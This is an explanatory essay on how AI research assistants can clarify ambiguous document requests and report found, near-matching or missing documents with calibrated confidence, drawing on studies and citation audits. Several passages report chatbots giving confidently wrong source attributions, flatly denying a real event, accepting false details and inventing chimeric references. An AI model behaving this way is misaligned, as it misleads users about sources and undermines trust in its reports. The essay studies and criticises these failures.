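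Someone who wants to quote Turing's BBC broadcast about whether machines can think could mean the 1951 talk or the 1952 discussion. Both fit equally well, so p is 0.5, and with a loss of 100 minutes the expected loss is 50. Asking whether Turing spoke alone or with other people would separate the two. Even if only 40 percent of people could remember, the question would save 20 minutes on average and take 3. Asking which BBC station carried the broadcast would not help, because both programmes went out on the Third Programme.

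This is an example of a general idea, the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). Researchers have recently built it into assistants. The program in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) asks a question only if the estimated value of asking, after subtracting a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting at once. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues tested a similar rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best rules the team had tuned by hand for each task.

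The rule depends on an accurate p. If an assistant puts the 1950 article at 99 percent when it should be 76, it will calculate the expected loss from a potential 100-minute loss as 1 minute instead of 24, and won't ask.

### Asking first or asking alongside

A middle course is to deliver the candidate, point out the mismatch and ask the question in the same message. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, leaned toward this approach in the 2025 wording quoted in *SpecEval* (2025). Under that wording, the assistant should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

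Whether this is better than asking first depends on whether the person reads the note. Suppose the note takes half a minute to read, and someone who reads it and has the wrong document loses another 5 minutes. If one person in ten overlooks the note, the train reader's expected loss is about 1.8 minutes, less than with asking first (3 minutes) or handing over the article without comment (2.4 minutes). The editor's expected loss is about 13.6 minutes, because overlooking the note still leads to the full loss of 500 minutes, so asking first is better.

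People do overlook such questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes user studies of an assistant for health questions. Nearly everyone answered the assistant's questions in the first study, but when it gave longer answers in the second, only 1 of 10 participants answered directly. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical. The numbers are tiny, but the results suggest that a question alongside a document should be short and easy to spot.

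Asking first has its own drawback. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated in the brief. People who had been asked questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision they had been asked about. The questions also made the answers more personalised, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from being asked.

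If the same thing happens with documents, someone who has just told the assistant which edition they need will be less likely to check that they got it. The assistant should still state the edition when it delivers the file.

### Whether language models ask useful questions

Older models rarely asked clarifying questions on their own. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten of them on 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models typically recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5 percent of ambiguous cases. Adding retrieved passages made them ask even less, which is worrying for a research assistant because it nearly always works from retrieved text. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5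 Sonnet, which are now well out of date.

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to the near-match problem. Each of its 210 questions describes an obscure target using only features that it shares with a better-known alternative. The model can search, or ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions about the target's other features. GPT-5 did best of 17 models, with 13.7 percent correct. It got 67.9 percent when given the missing details at the start. Search alone barely helped, because searching can't reveal which of two things a person has in mind.

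The scores are low partly because the team rewrote questions that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking anything. In about 70 percent of its failures, GPT-5 answered after asking little or nothing, and in one trial, making it ask eight questions raised its accuracy from 20 to 40 percent. But GPT-4o-mini asked questions in 74 percent of its turns and still got only 7 percent right.

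Newer models ask more, but they are still poor at choosing what to ask. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and three other models on 43 planning tasks in which a simulated person held facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, such as a van that had to be back by 10:00, while others sounded just as important but made no difference, such as a similar deadline for a different van. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't. On the larger tasks this gap disappeared, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37 percent of what it needed even though it asked about 11 questions per task.

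Planning delivery routes is very different from finding a paper, and a document request usually has fewer unknowns. A language model could also compare the candidates' records first and ask about a detail on which they differ. Finding such a detail is much easier than working out how a deadline affects a timetable. None of these experiments tested this approach.

Tang and colleagues also recorded how real people reply to a wrong plan. In 43 percent of replies, participants rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without supplying the missing fact, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary simulated user. The 19 participants were playing a role and had been told to answer only specific questions, but the behaviour is familiar. Someone who receives the wrong Turing essay may just write "no, not that one". The assistant should then ask which detail is wrong, because searching again with the same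 information will probably return the same essay.

### Where the comparison with librarians fails

Taylor's librarians were suspicious of nearly every request, and one spoke of being "eternally suspicious". That much suspicion would be tiresome in an assistant, because many people who search scholarly literature want one known paper. Fris and colleagues cite estimates that such searches make up as much as 57 percent of queries. If someone pastes a complete citation, the record matches it and nothing suggests they need another version, the assistant should fetch the paper without asking what it's for.

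A librarian might spend half an hour on a search, so it makes sense to ask questions first. An assistant can run several searches in the time it takes a person to answer one question, and the searches often make the question unnecessary. But an assistant may have only a line of text to go on, while a librarian can see when someone looks puzzled and may know their work.

A librarian in 1968 could also assume that a printed reference, however garbled, referred to a real document. Today the details may come from a chatbot, and the person may not think to mention it, so asking "Where did you see it?" now helps the librarian find out whether the document exists.

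A librarian usually hands over the book, so the reader sees the title page and may notice that it's the wrong edition. An assistant often gives only a summary or a quotation, so the reader doesn't see the details on the title page unless the assistant includes them.

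## How to word the report

Commercial chatbots reported their finds badly in two early tests by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University.

The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) describes the first test. The researchers took ten quotations from each of 20 publications, choosing ones whose source appeared in the top three Google or Bing results, and asked ChatGPT where each came from. ChatGPT got 153 of the 200 partly or wholly wrong. Only seven of its answers used a word such as "appears" or "might" or said it couldn't find the article, so at least 146 wrong answers carried no warning. For example, it attributed a quotation from a letter to the editor in the *Orlando Sentinel* to a *Time* article published ten days earlier. OpenAI called this an atypical test of its product. That may be fair for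 everyday use, but tracing a passage to its source is a normal task for a research assistant.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the centre repeated the exercise in early 2025 with eight tools and 1,600 queries. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more articles right than their free equivalents but also more wrong, because they declined less often. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so nobody expected a perfect score, but a tool can still report that it couldn't reach an article. The researchers ran each query only once, and the same query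 can produce a different answer the next time. Most of these products also have successors now, so the error rates are out of date.

Some of the errors were near-matches. Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated copies of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT traced a *New York Times* investigation to a website that had plagiarised it. One extra sentence would have fixed Perplexity's answers: "The *Texas Tribune* published this story, and the link goes to a syndicated copy." ChatGPT's error is harder to fix because the plagiarised page doesn't name the real source.

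Nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer tools. The nearest later measurement is in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. Four of the six got more than 90 percent right. In a separate check, removing the answer options lowered average accuracy from 86.9 to about 71 percent. The team classified 1,497 errors and found that 32.7 percent came from a source on the right topic with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant mariners, but the answer came from English-language sources that gave 10 to 12 percent. Readers have a chance to notice such a switch if the chatbot names its source and says what the figure covers.

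Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one claim in nine had no support in its cited source.

Chatbots also still make overconfident denials. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that *Wired* asked chatbots about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a few hours after it happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity said, correctly, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", but it also suggested that the person asking had probably seen misinformation. The date was the most useful part of the answer because it showed how old the information was, but the rest of the wording made it easy to miss.

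### What a good report contains

The first sentence should name the document that the assistant found and explain how it relates to the request. The assistant should use a specific phrase, such as "a reprint of", "a later version of" or "a different talk by the same author", because "similar to" and "related to" could describe anything from an identical copy to a coincidence. It should give the document's own title, date and place of publication, even when these differ from what the person typed.

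The report should next state which details agree and which conflict. For "Turing's 1956 article in *Mind*", the assistant could write, "The author and journal match, but *Mind* published the article in October 1950. 1956 is the date of a reprint." If the assistant corrects the year without saying so, the person may not notice and may leave 1956 in their own footnote. Models also tend to accept mistakes in a question. When Suzgun and colleagues added false details to their questions, accuracy fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. Stating the conflict at least requires the assistant to compare the details.

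The report should also state how much of the document the assistant read, usually in a few words such as "I read only the abstract". It should then say what the person can safely do based on that reading. A contents list may be enough to order the right book, but it isn't enough to quote an author.

If any doubt remains, the report ends with a way to settle it. A specific check, such as "See whether the essay begins 'I propose to consider the question'", takes the person ten seconds. This is more useful than "Please verify this information", which doesn't tell them what to check. If only the person has the answer, the report ends with a question.

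Few reports need all of this. An exact match leaves no conflict or doubt to explain, so two sentences are enough. The assistant can generally leave out anything that couldn't change what the person does next. I would still include the edition and the reading depth, because they take only a few words and matter for uses the person hasn't mentioned.

### Sample reports

In the sample reports below, the assistant has already made the checks mentioned. The example about a different version of a paper uses two real versions of a study. The first was posted as *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, and its abstract mentions only multiple-choice questions. The later version, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), adds short-answer questions.

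| Find | Good report | Overclaiming | Over-hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "This is the paper you asked for: Alan Turing, 'Computing Machinery and Intelligence', *Mind*, volume 59, October 1950, pages 433 to 460. I read the full text." | "This is Turing's paper. It contains no errors and he never corrected it." | "I found a paper that appears to resemble your description. I can't guarantee that it's the right one, so please verify every detail." |
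| Reprint | "I found Turing's 1950 paper in a reprint, as 'Can a Machine Think?' in volume 4 of James R. Newman's *The World of Mathematics* (1956). The opening and all seven section headings match the text in *Mind*, but I didn't compare every line. It's fine for following the argument. For quotations and page numbers, use *Mind*, volume 59, pages 433 to 460." | "Here is Turing's article from *Mind*, complete and unabridged." | "I found an essay by Turing that may be related to your request. The title, date and publisher are all different." |
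| Another version | "The paper you asked for has a later version with a new title, 'What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know'. I read the later version in full, but only the abstract of the first. The later one adds short-answer questions, so cite it for those results. For the first version's wording, look in the preprint's version history." | "Here is the paper you asked for. It tests multiple-choice and short-answer questions." | "I found a paper on the same subject, but the title is different, so I can't tell whether there's a connection." |
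| Two rival candidates | "Two BBC programmes fit your description. Turing gave a talk, 'Can digital computers think?', on May 15, 1951. In January 1952 he joined a discussion, 'Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?' I've seen only the catalogue entries. Do you remember whether he spoke alone?" | "The broadcast you want is 'Can digital computers think?', from 1951." | "Turing broadcast more than once, so it's impossible to know what you have in mind." |
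| Weak lead, for a request for a letter Turing wrote in 1956 about teaching a machine like a child | "I haven't identified this letter. The closest thing I found is the last section of Turing's 1950 paper in *Mind*, which proposes teaching a machine as one would teach a child. The subject fits, but it isn't a letter, and Turing died in 1954. Where did you read about it?" | "You're thinking of the last section of 'Computing Machinery and Intelligence'." | "I found nothing definite, although some of Turing's writings may be relevant." |

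Most of the over-hedged reports leave out something the assistant knows, though they sound modest. The overclaiming reports are shorter and more pleasant to read, and some of them may turn out to be right. The person who asked for a letter could well have been thinking of the 1950 paper, but the assistant has no good grounds for telling them so.

An assistant can show how sure it is of a match largely through the phrase it chooses. It can use "this is" for an identification, "fits your description" for a candidate, and "the closest thing I found" for a lead. If it keeps to these uses, it won't need many adverbs.

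### Graded vocabularies from other fields

Several professions have had to express partial confidence for much longer than software has, and some of their methods would suit an assistant.

Under the second edition of the Anglo-American Cataloguing Rules, library cataloguers put a date in square brackets when they took it from somewhere other than the book itself. Inside the brackets, "1950?" means a probable year, "ca. 1950" an approximate one, and "1950 or 1951" one of two possible years. Linguists draw a similar distinction. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) calls words like "about" approximators, because they loosen the content of a claim, as "ca." does. It calls phrases like "I think" plausibility shields, because they weaken the speaker's commitment to the claim, much as the question mark does in "1950?".

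This system is useful because it marks one detail as uncertain without casting doubt on the rest of the record. The brackets wouldn't work in a chat, since few people outside libraries know what they mean, but the assistant can write "probably 1950, according to the publisher's list."

Auction houses use set terms for the link between a painting and an artist. In Christie's catalogues, "attributed to" means that the house thinks the work is probably by the artist, at least in part. "Studio of" means that someone in the artist's workshop made it, "manner of" that it imitates the artist's style but dates from later, and "after" that it copies a known work. Only "attributed to" is mainly about probability. The other terms describe different relations, and the house might be quite sure of any of them. An assistant should also separate how two documents are related from how sure it is, so that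 "this is certainly a reprint" isn't confused with "this is probably the original". Borrowing the catalogues' terms is risky, because a newcomer could easily read "manner of Rembrandt" as praise. The catalogues include a glossary to prevent such misreadings.

Lawyers use signals before a citation to show how well the source supports a statement. In the *Bluebook*, the main American guide to legal citation, no signal means that the source directly states the point. "See" means that the reader must take a small inferential step, and "cf." means that the source supports a different point that is close enough to help. These signals don't express doubt about which document the source is. Lawyers also often add a short explanation in parentheses after a citation, particularly one with "cf.", to tell the reader why the source is there, and this habit is worth copying.

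American intelligence agencies define words of likelihood as probability ranges. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets seven ranges, including "unlikely" for 20 to 45 percent, "likely" for 55 to 80, "very likely" for 80 to 95 and "almost certain" for 95 to 99. The Turing candidate that scored 76 percent would be "likely". Using these ranges would stop an assistant from writing "probably" for 60 percent one day and 95 the next. But they require a reliable probability, and an assistant that has compared a few catalogue fields seldom has one. Readers who haven't seen the table will also interpret "likely" in their own way.

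Another of the directive's rules applies more easily to an assistant's report. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse how probable something is with how good the evidence is. Likewise, "This is probably the right paper. I've seen only its abstract" is clearer than "I have moderate confidence that this is probably the right paper."

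### How readers interpret confidence language

Most people take a plain statement as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90 percent of the time, and on openings with no expression of confidence almost as often. When the agent expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time. When the phrase fell between certainty and doubt, some relied on the answer and others chose to look it up. An assistant that hasn't confirmed something therefore has to say so, because leaving out "certainly" doesn't convey doubt.

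The same team ran three further experiments with 25 new people in each. Participants answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had been right to trust the agent. When the agent's wording matched its accuracy, they made the right choice 97 percent of the time. In another group, the agent was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 questions, and its wording matched its accuracy after that. Those participants made the right choice on only 86 percent of the later questions. In the third group, the agent expressed needless doubt about five correct answers, and participants recovered to 98 percent. The groups are small and the task is artificial, but the difference suggests that a false identification does more lasting damage than an unnecessary hedge.

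Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on a larger scale. They asked 404 people, in four groups, eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The fourth group saw no AI answers.

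| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges improved participants' overall accuracy, but the gain from impersonal hedges was too small to be statistically reliable. Even with hedges, participants did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than a group who answered the same questions without seeing its answers.

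Random hedges helped here because the system was wrong so often. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the system was right. If those effects held elsewhere, random impersonal hedges would help only when the system was right less than about 57 percent of the time. For first-person hedges, the limit would be roughly 70 percent. These figures are rough and exploratory, but a good research assistant should be right more often than either limit, so it needs to hedge the doubtful answers specifically.

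The wording also affected where people thought the doubt came from. About 21 percent of those who saw first-person hedges attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7 percent of those who saw impersonal ones. When an assistant reports a document it found, the doubt usually comes from the limits of what it has read. "It's unclear whether this is the same essay" sounds as if scholars haven't settled the question. "I haven't opened the anthology" is more accurate, and the person can resolve the doubt by opening it.

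Hedges may also encourage people to look at the source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot in which adding "I'm not sure" increased how often people opened the source, from 30 to 70 percent of answers. After opening it, they accepted 58 percent of answers with a matching source and 16 percent of those with an unrelated one. But the pilot had only six participants, and Kim, Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups in how often people clicked on links.

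Numbers are more precise than words, but only if they are right. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Those who saw only the answer ended with 69.0 percent accuracy and 77.7 percent average confidence. Those who also saw the model's stated confidence ended with 69.9 percent accuracy and 84.5 percent average confidence. Seeing the model's confidence barely improved accuracy, but it widened the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy from about 9 points to about 15.

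According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a model's "I think" or "probably" often doesn't match its internal confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 participants to read a model's explanations and estimate the chance that its answers were correct. With ordinary explanations, their estimates were too high. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, participants judged more accurately whether the answers were correct.

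The models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, but the length effect is in how readers respond, and there's no obvious reason for that to have changed. This is a good argument for short reports. An assistant can also describe what it checked instead of relying on its own sense of confidence. If it says "The opening sentence matches," the person can test whether that's true.

### Whether caveats tire readers

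The main objection to caveats is that people tire of them and stop reading them. Caveats can also make a useful answer look weak. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews earlier research and reports that hedges make arguments seem less sound and authors less credible, although readers trust descriptions of medical research more when they contain hedges. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for plain answers. One complained that it was "very non-committal".

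General warnings deserve much of this criticism. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with cards that explained particular risks of using AI for health information. Among 500 participants, the cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Confidence about deciding when to use AI didn't improve overall. It averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be chance, though people with more knowledge of AI did gain some confidence from the cards. The experiment shows that people can become warier of a system without feeling better able to judge when to rely on it, but it didn't test a caveat attached to a single answer.

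A warning has to be selective to be informative. Suppose an assistant identifies the right document 80 percent of the time. If it attaches the same warning to every report, the warning doesn't help the person judge whether a particular report is right. If it instead warns about 70 percent of its wrong identifications and only 10 percent of its right ones, a report with a warning is right 36 percent of the time, and one without is right 92 percent of the time. The person also has far fewer warnings to read, because only 22 percent of reports carry one.

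If the assistant names the specific discrepancy, the person also knows where to look. An editor who reads "This may not be the right document" has to check the whole citation. With "Your footnote gives page 2104, but the article in *Mind* ends on page 460", the editor can go straight to the anthology. They may also recognise the discrepancy as their own typing error and dismiss it immediately.

The experimental support for this is indirect. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, a search tool highlighted individual car measurements in which the model had low confidence. Kim, Liao and colleagues count this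 among the results in favour of showing uncertainty. No one seems to have compared giving a general warning with stating a specific discrepancy in a report about a found document.

The assistant should still limit how many discrepancies it mentions, to avoid tiring the reader. With Newman's anthology, someone reading for interest needs only "a 1956 reprint under another title", while an editor needs the page numbers first. If the assistant doesn't know the reader's purpose, it should put the discrepancy that could do the most harm in the first two sentences and leave minor ones for a follow-up.

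### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, covers both overclaiming and underclaiming. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, to share relevant information by default, and to avoid deliberate vagueness. Anthropic also rules out creating a false impression through technically true statements. For instance, "Turing's essay on machine thought appeared in a 1956 anthology" is true, but it would mislead someone who asked when he proposed his test.

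OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst, a confident wrong answer. The 2025 wording added a rule of thumb that the model should express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the person does. The October 2026 revision organises the guidance under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. It drops much of the detailed advice on style, on the grounds that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

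The 2024 ranking works well for factual questions but less well for weak leads. It puts giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong answer, which would be a reason not to show the 1950 paper to someone who remembers a letter. But a wrong lead does the person little harm, and if the assistant clearly labels it as a lead, it isn't presenting it as the answer.

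## How to report that nothing was found

When a search turns up not even a weak lead, the assistant could write "I did not find it", "it is not in this index" or "it does not exist". These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

The assistant can say "I did not find it" after any unsuccessful search, because the statement describes only the search. To say "It is not in this index", the assistant has to know that its query ran properly and that the database doesn't hold the document under another title or spelling. A search can't establish "It does not exist", because that claim covers every library, archive and website in the world, and no search reaches all of them.

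Suppose an assistant searches Crossref for "Can a Machine Think?", the reprint of Turing's essay in Newman's 1956 anthology, and gets no result. The reprint probably has no DOI, so it may well be missing from the index even though libraries hold the anthology. *MagTrace* (2026), which checks citations in language models' answers, searches for each title in Crossref and then in OpenAlex because Crossref indexes older work poorly.

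An assistant can justifiably say that a document is not in a small collection if it has checked a complete list of the contents. For example, an assistant that has read the contents lists of every 1956 issue of *Mind* can write that the journal published no article by Turing that year, but it can't conclude that nothing by Turing came out elsewhere.

### What a failed search shows

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the document exists, and c the chance that the search would find it if it did. After a failed search, the probability that the document exists is

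p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

Suppose 1,000 people ask for documents and 900 of the documents exist, so p is 0.9. If c is 0.95, the search finds 855 of them and misses 45. It also finds nothing for the 100 people whose documents don't exist. That makes 145 failed searches, and in 45 of them, or 31 percent, the document exists. If c is 0.6, the search misses 360 existing documents, so the document exists in 360 of 460 failed searches, or 78 percent.

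A failed search is a poor reason to tell someone that their document does not exist. Even with the better search, that answer would be wrong nearly a third of the time. When the weaker search finds nothing, the document is still more likely to exist than not.

An assistant can estimate c by running the same search for similar documents that are known to exist. If it finds six out of ten other essays from 1950s anthologies, c is about 0.6. If the server timed out or refused the connection, the search could not have found anything, so c is 0 and the probability stays at p.

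A second search adds little if it is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. For example, two indexes searched by title will both miss a document if the title is wrong. If the second search also had a 60 percent chance of success, independent of the first, another failure would lower the probability that the document exists from 78 to 59 percent. If it would find only a tenth of what the first one missed, the probability would fall only to 76 percent. Searching the same index by author may be more useful than trying the same title in a third index.

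Where the request came from affects p. When Topaz, Zhang and colleagues asked 26 models for biomedical references without letting them search, about 43 percent of the answers gave the title of a real paper. With p at 0.43, the chance that the paper exists after a failed search is 4 percent if c is 0.95, and 23 percent if c is 0.6.

### The audit of 50 survey papers

In January 2026, a preprint reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 recent surveys on language models led to no digital object. Its author withdrew the figure that November. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains that a reader had asked how the figure fitted the preprint's own breakdown of errors, and that looking into the question exposed faults in the program, the statistics and the stated dates of the surveys.

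The program read the citations from PDF files. Where the conversion to text lost the space after a DOI, the program took the next words as part of the DOI. One DOI went to the lookup with "URL" and a web address attached to its end. The lookup failed, and the program recorded the DOI as invented. Of the 154 citations it classed as broken links, 116 had extra text of this kind and 33 had lost their endings. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contain a third of the references.

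İlter then traced all 939 citations that the program had flagged. The new check automatically confirmed that 652 were real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the remaining 79 was fabricated either. The first audit had therefore missed every fabricated reference in the papers.

For the correction, İlter read the references from the authors' LaTeX source files, which avoids the damage that PDF conversion causes. The new program looked up each DOI and arXiv number and compared the title on record with the title in the reference. If neither identifier confirmed the work, it searched Crossref and OpenAlex. It accepted titles that were at least 85 percent similar, with some safeguards. It gave every reference one of seven outcomes.

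| Outcome | Meaning | References |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | An identifier or a title search confirms the work | 8,645 |
| Partial match | The closest title is between 50 and 85 percent similar | 277 |
| Grey literature | A web page, dataset, piece of software or similar source | 261 |
| Metadata error | The work exists, but its identifier is dead or leads elsewhere | 41 |
| Not found | Every lookup worked, and no title was 50 percent similar | 37 |
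| Identifier mismatch | The identifier leads to another work, and the title search finds nothing | 12 |
| Not checked | A lookup failed, or the entry had too little text to search | 8 |

Under İlter's rule, a failed lookup never counts as evidence that a reference doesn't exist. If a lookup fails and nothing else settles the matter, the reference goes under "Not checked". Munin's outcome codes likewise distinguish an unread document from a missing answer.

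*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for people who assess computing dissertations, recommends flagging a reference immediately if its DOI doesn't resolve or its link is dead. That is a reasonable way to choose which references a person should check first, but not to decide whether they are fabricated. İlter found two real works with identifiers that the Association for Computing Machinery displays as DOIs but never registered, so they can't resolve for anyone. Some current tools still report every unanswered query as a possible fabrication.

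After the automatic check, 326 references remained in doubt. İlter searched for them again, compared their authors and judged each one by hand, with help from Claude. Of these, 309 pointed to real sources, 13 were fabrications and four stayed unresolved. The 13 fabrications were 0.14 percent of the 9,012 checkable references, a share that would rise to 0.19 percent if all four unresolved references were also fabrications.

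These numbers show the effect of a high p. The automatic check confirmed about 97 percent of the real sources, yet about 95 percent of the references it couldn't confirm were also real, because so few references were fabricated to begin with. The second search left 138 references with no match, and only 7 of those were fabricated. Many of the real ones were blog posts, technical reports and theses, which the indexes often lack.

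Nobody independently checked the correction's verdicts, and 280 of them rest on the retrieved records and general knowledge instead of an individual search. But a few wrong verdicts wouldn't bring the rate anywhere near 17 percent.

### Fabrications built from real papers

Eight of the 13 fabrications were first labeled "Partial match" because their titles resembled those of real works. Nine of the 13 were chimeric references, which can borrow enough of a real title to exceed 50 percent similarity but change enough to stay below 85 percent. An assistant that takes "partial match" to mean a real paper with a small mistake would accept such a reference.

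One reference is to "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling", by Zhang, Chen and Zhao, at EMNLP 2024. REPE is a real method, but Zhu and colleagues introduced it in a short paper at ACL 2024 whose title begins "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners". Another reference attributes ContrastiveMix to Lin, Chen and Liu and describes it as a method for understanding speech in several languages. The real ContrastiveMix paper is by Do, Lee and Hwang and is about searching for information across languages.

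A third reference has the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a well-known paper from 2023, but its authors are invented and "with GPT-4" has been added to the title. Anyone who checks only that the number works will think the reference is correct. Others are easier to spot, such as the one credited to "The AI Guy", which is among the four fabrications that İlter couldn't trace to any publication.

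Comparing authors caught only two of the nine chimeric references. It flagged 67 references whose titles resembled a real work by different people, but the other 65 weren't chimeric. The comparison works only if the title search first finds the real paper, and the search failed to do so for five of the seven missed references. The other two had altered titles but matching authors.

An assistant should therefore also search for any distinctive name in the title on its own. For the second example, it could write, "I found no paper with this title by Lin, Chen and Liu. There is a 2024 paper on ContrastiveMix by Do, Lee and Hwang, but it's about information retrieval. Could that be the one?" This is much more useful than "not found" because it gives the person a specific paper to check.

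*Testing Our Foundations* found a similar pattern in computing education research. Of the 464 suspicious references it examined, manual searches showed that only 30 were hallucinated. Seventeen of the 30 each combined a real title with false details, including at least one invented author. The other 13 matched no publication.

### How common invented references are

Even a low rate of hallucinated references can produce a large number of them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers from 2025 in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (mainly social science and law) and PubMed Central (biomedical articles) contain a total of 146,932 hallucinated references.

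The team first searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1 percent of the references. A language model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works. Another search with cleaner titles left 1.54 percent unmatched, and Google Scholar accounted for some of those. But some references had gone unmatched before anyone used chatbots to write papers, so the team treated that earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it:

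hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

By August 2025, this came to 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central. The annual total assumes that the trend continued until December.

Subtracting the earlier rate cancels out extraction errors like those in the first survey audit, as long as they stay equally common. If authors also began to cite more obscure material after 2022, that would account for some of the rise. But unmatched references rose most in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts show the most signs of AI writing, so chatbots are the most likely main cause. The method can help an assistant choose a value for p, but it can't show whether a particular reference is invented.

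An audit in *The Lancet* found a far lower rate for biomedicine. It identified 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references, or about 1 in 24,000, according to a statement by the University of Eastern Finland, which was part of the research team. The 0.27 percent for PubMed Central is about 1 in 370.

The definitions probably explain much of the gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) points out that the *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its number led to a record that didn't match and its title was missing from the major indexes. It therefore didn't count invented references with no number. The audit also includes 2023, when only one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

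Badalova and Mayr also tried five checking tools on references they had verified by hand. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references, so an assistant shouldn't pass on such a tool's result without checking it.

Invented references sometimes cluster. Eleven of the 13 that İlter found came from two papers, and the *Lancet* team describes an article in which 18 of 30 references were fake. Zhao and colleagues found, though, that most of the growth in invented references is in papers that contain only a few. If a person copied a reference from an article's bibliography, the assistant can check several of the references near it. If it can't find those either, p is much lower than the average for published papers.

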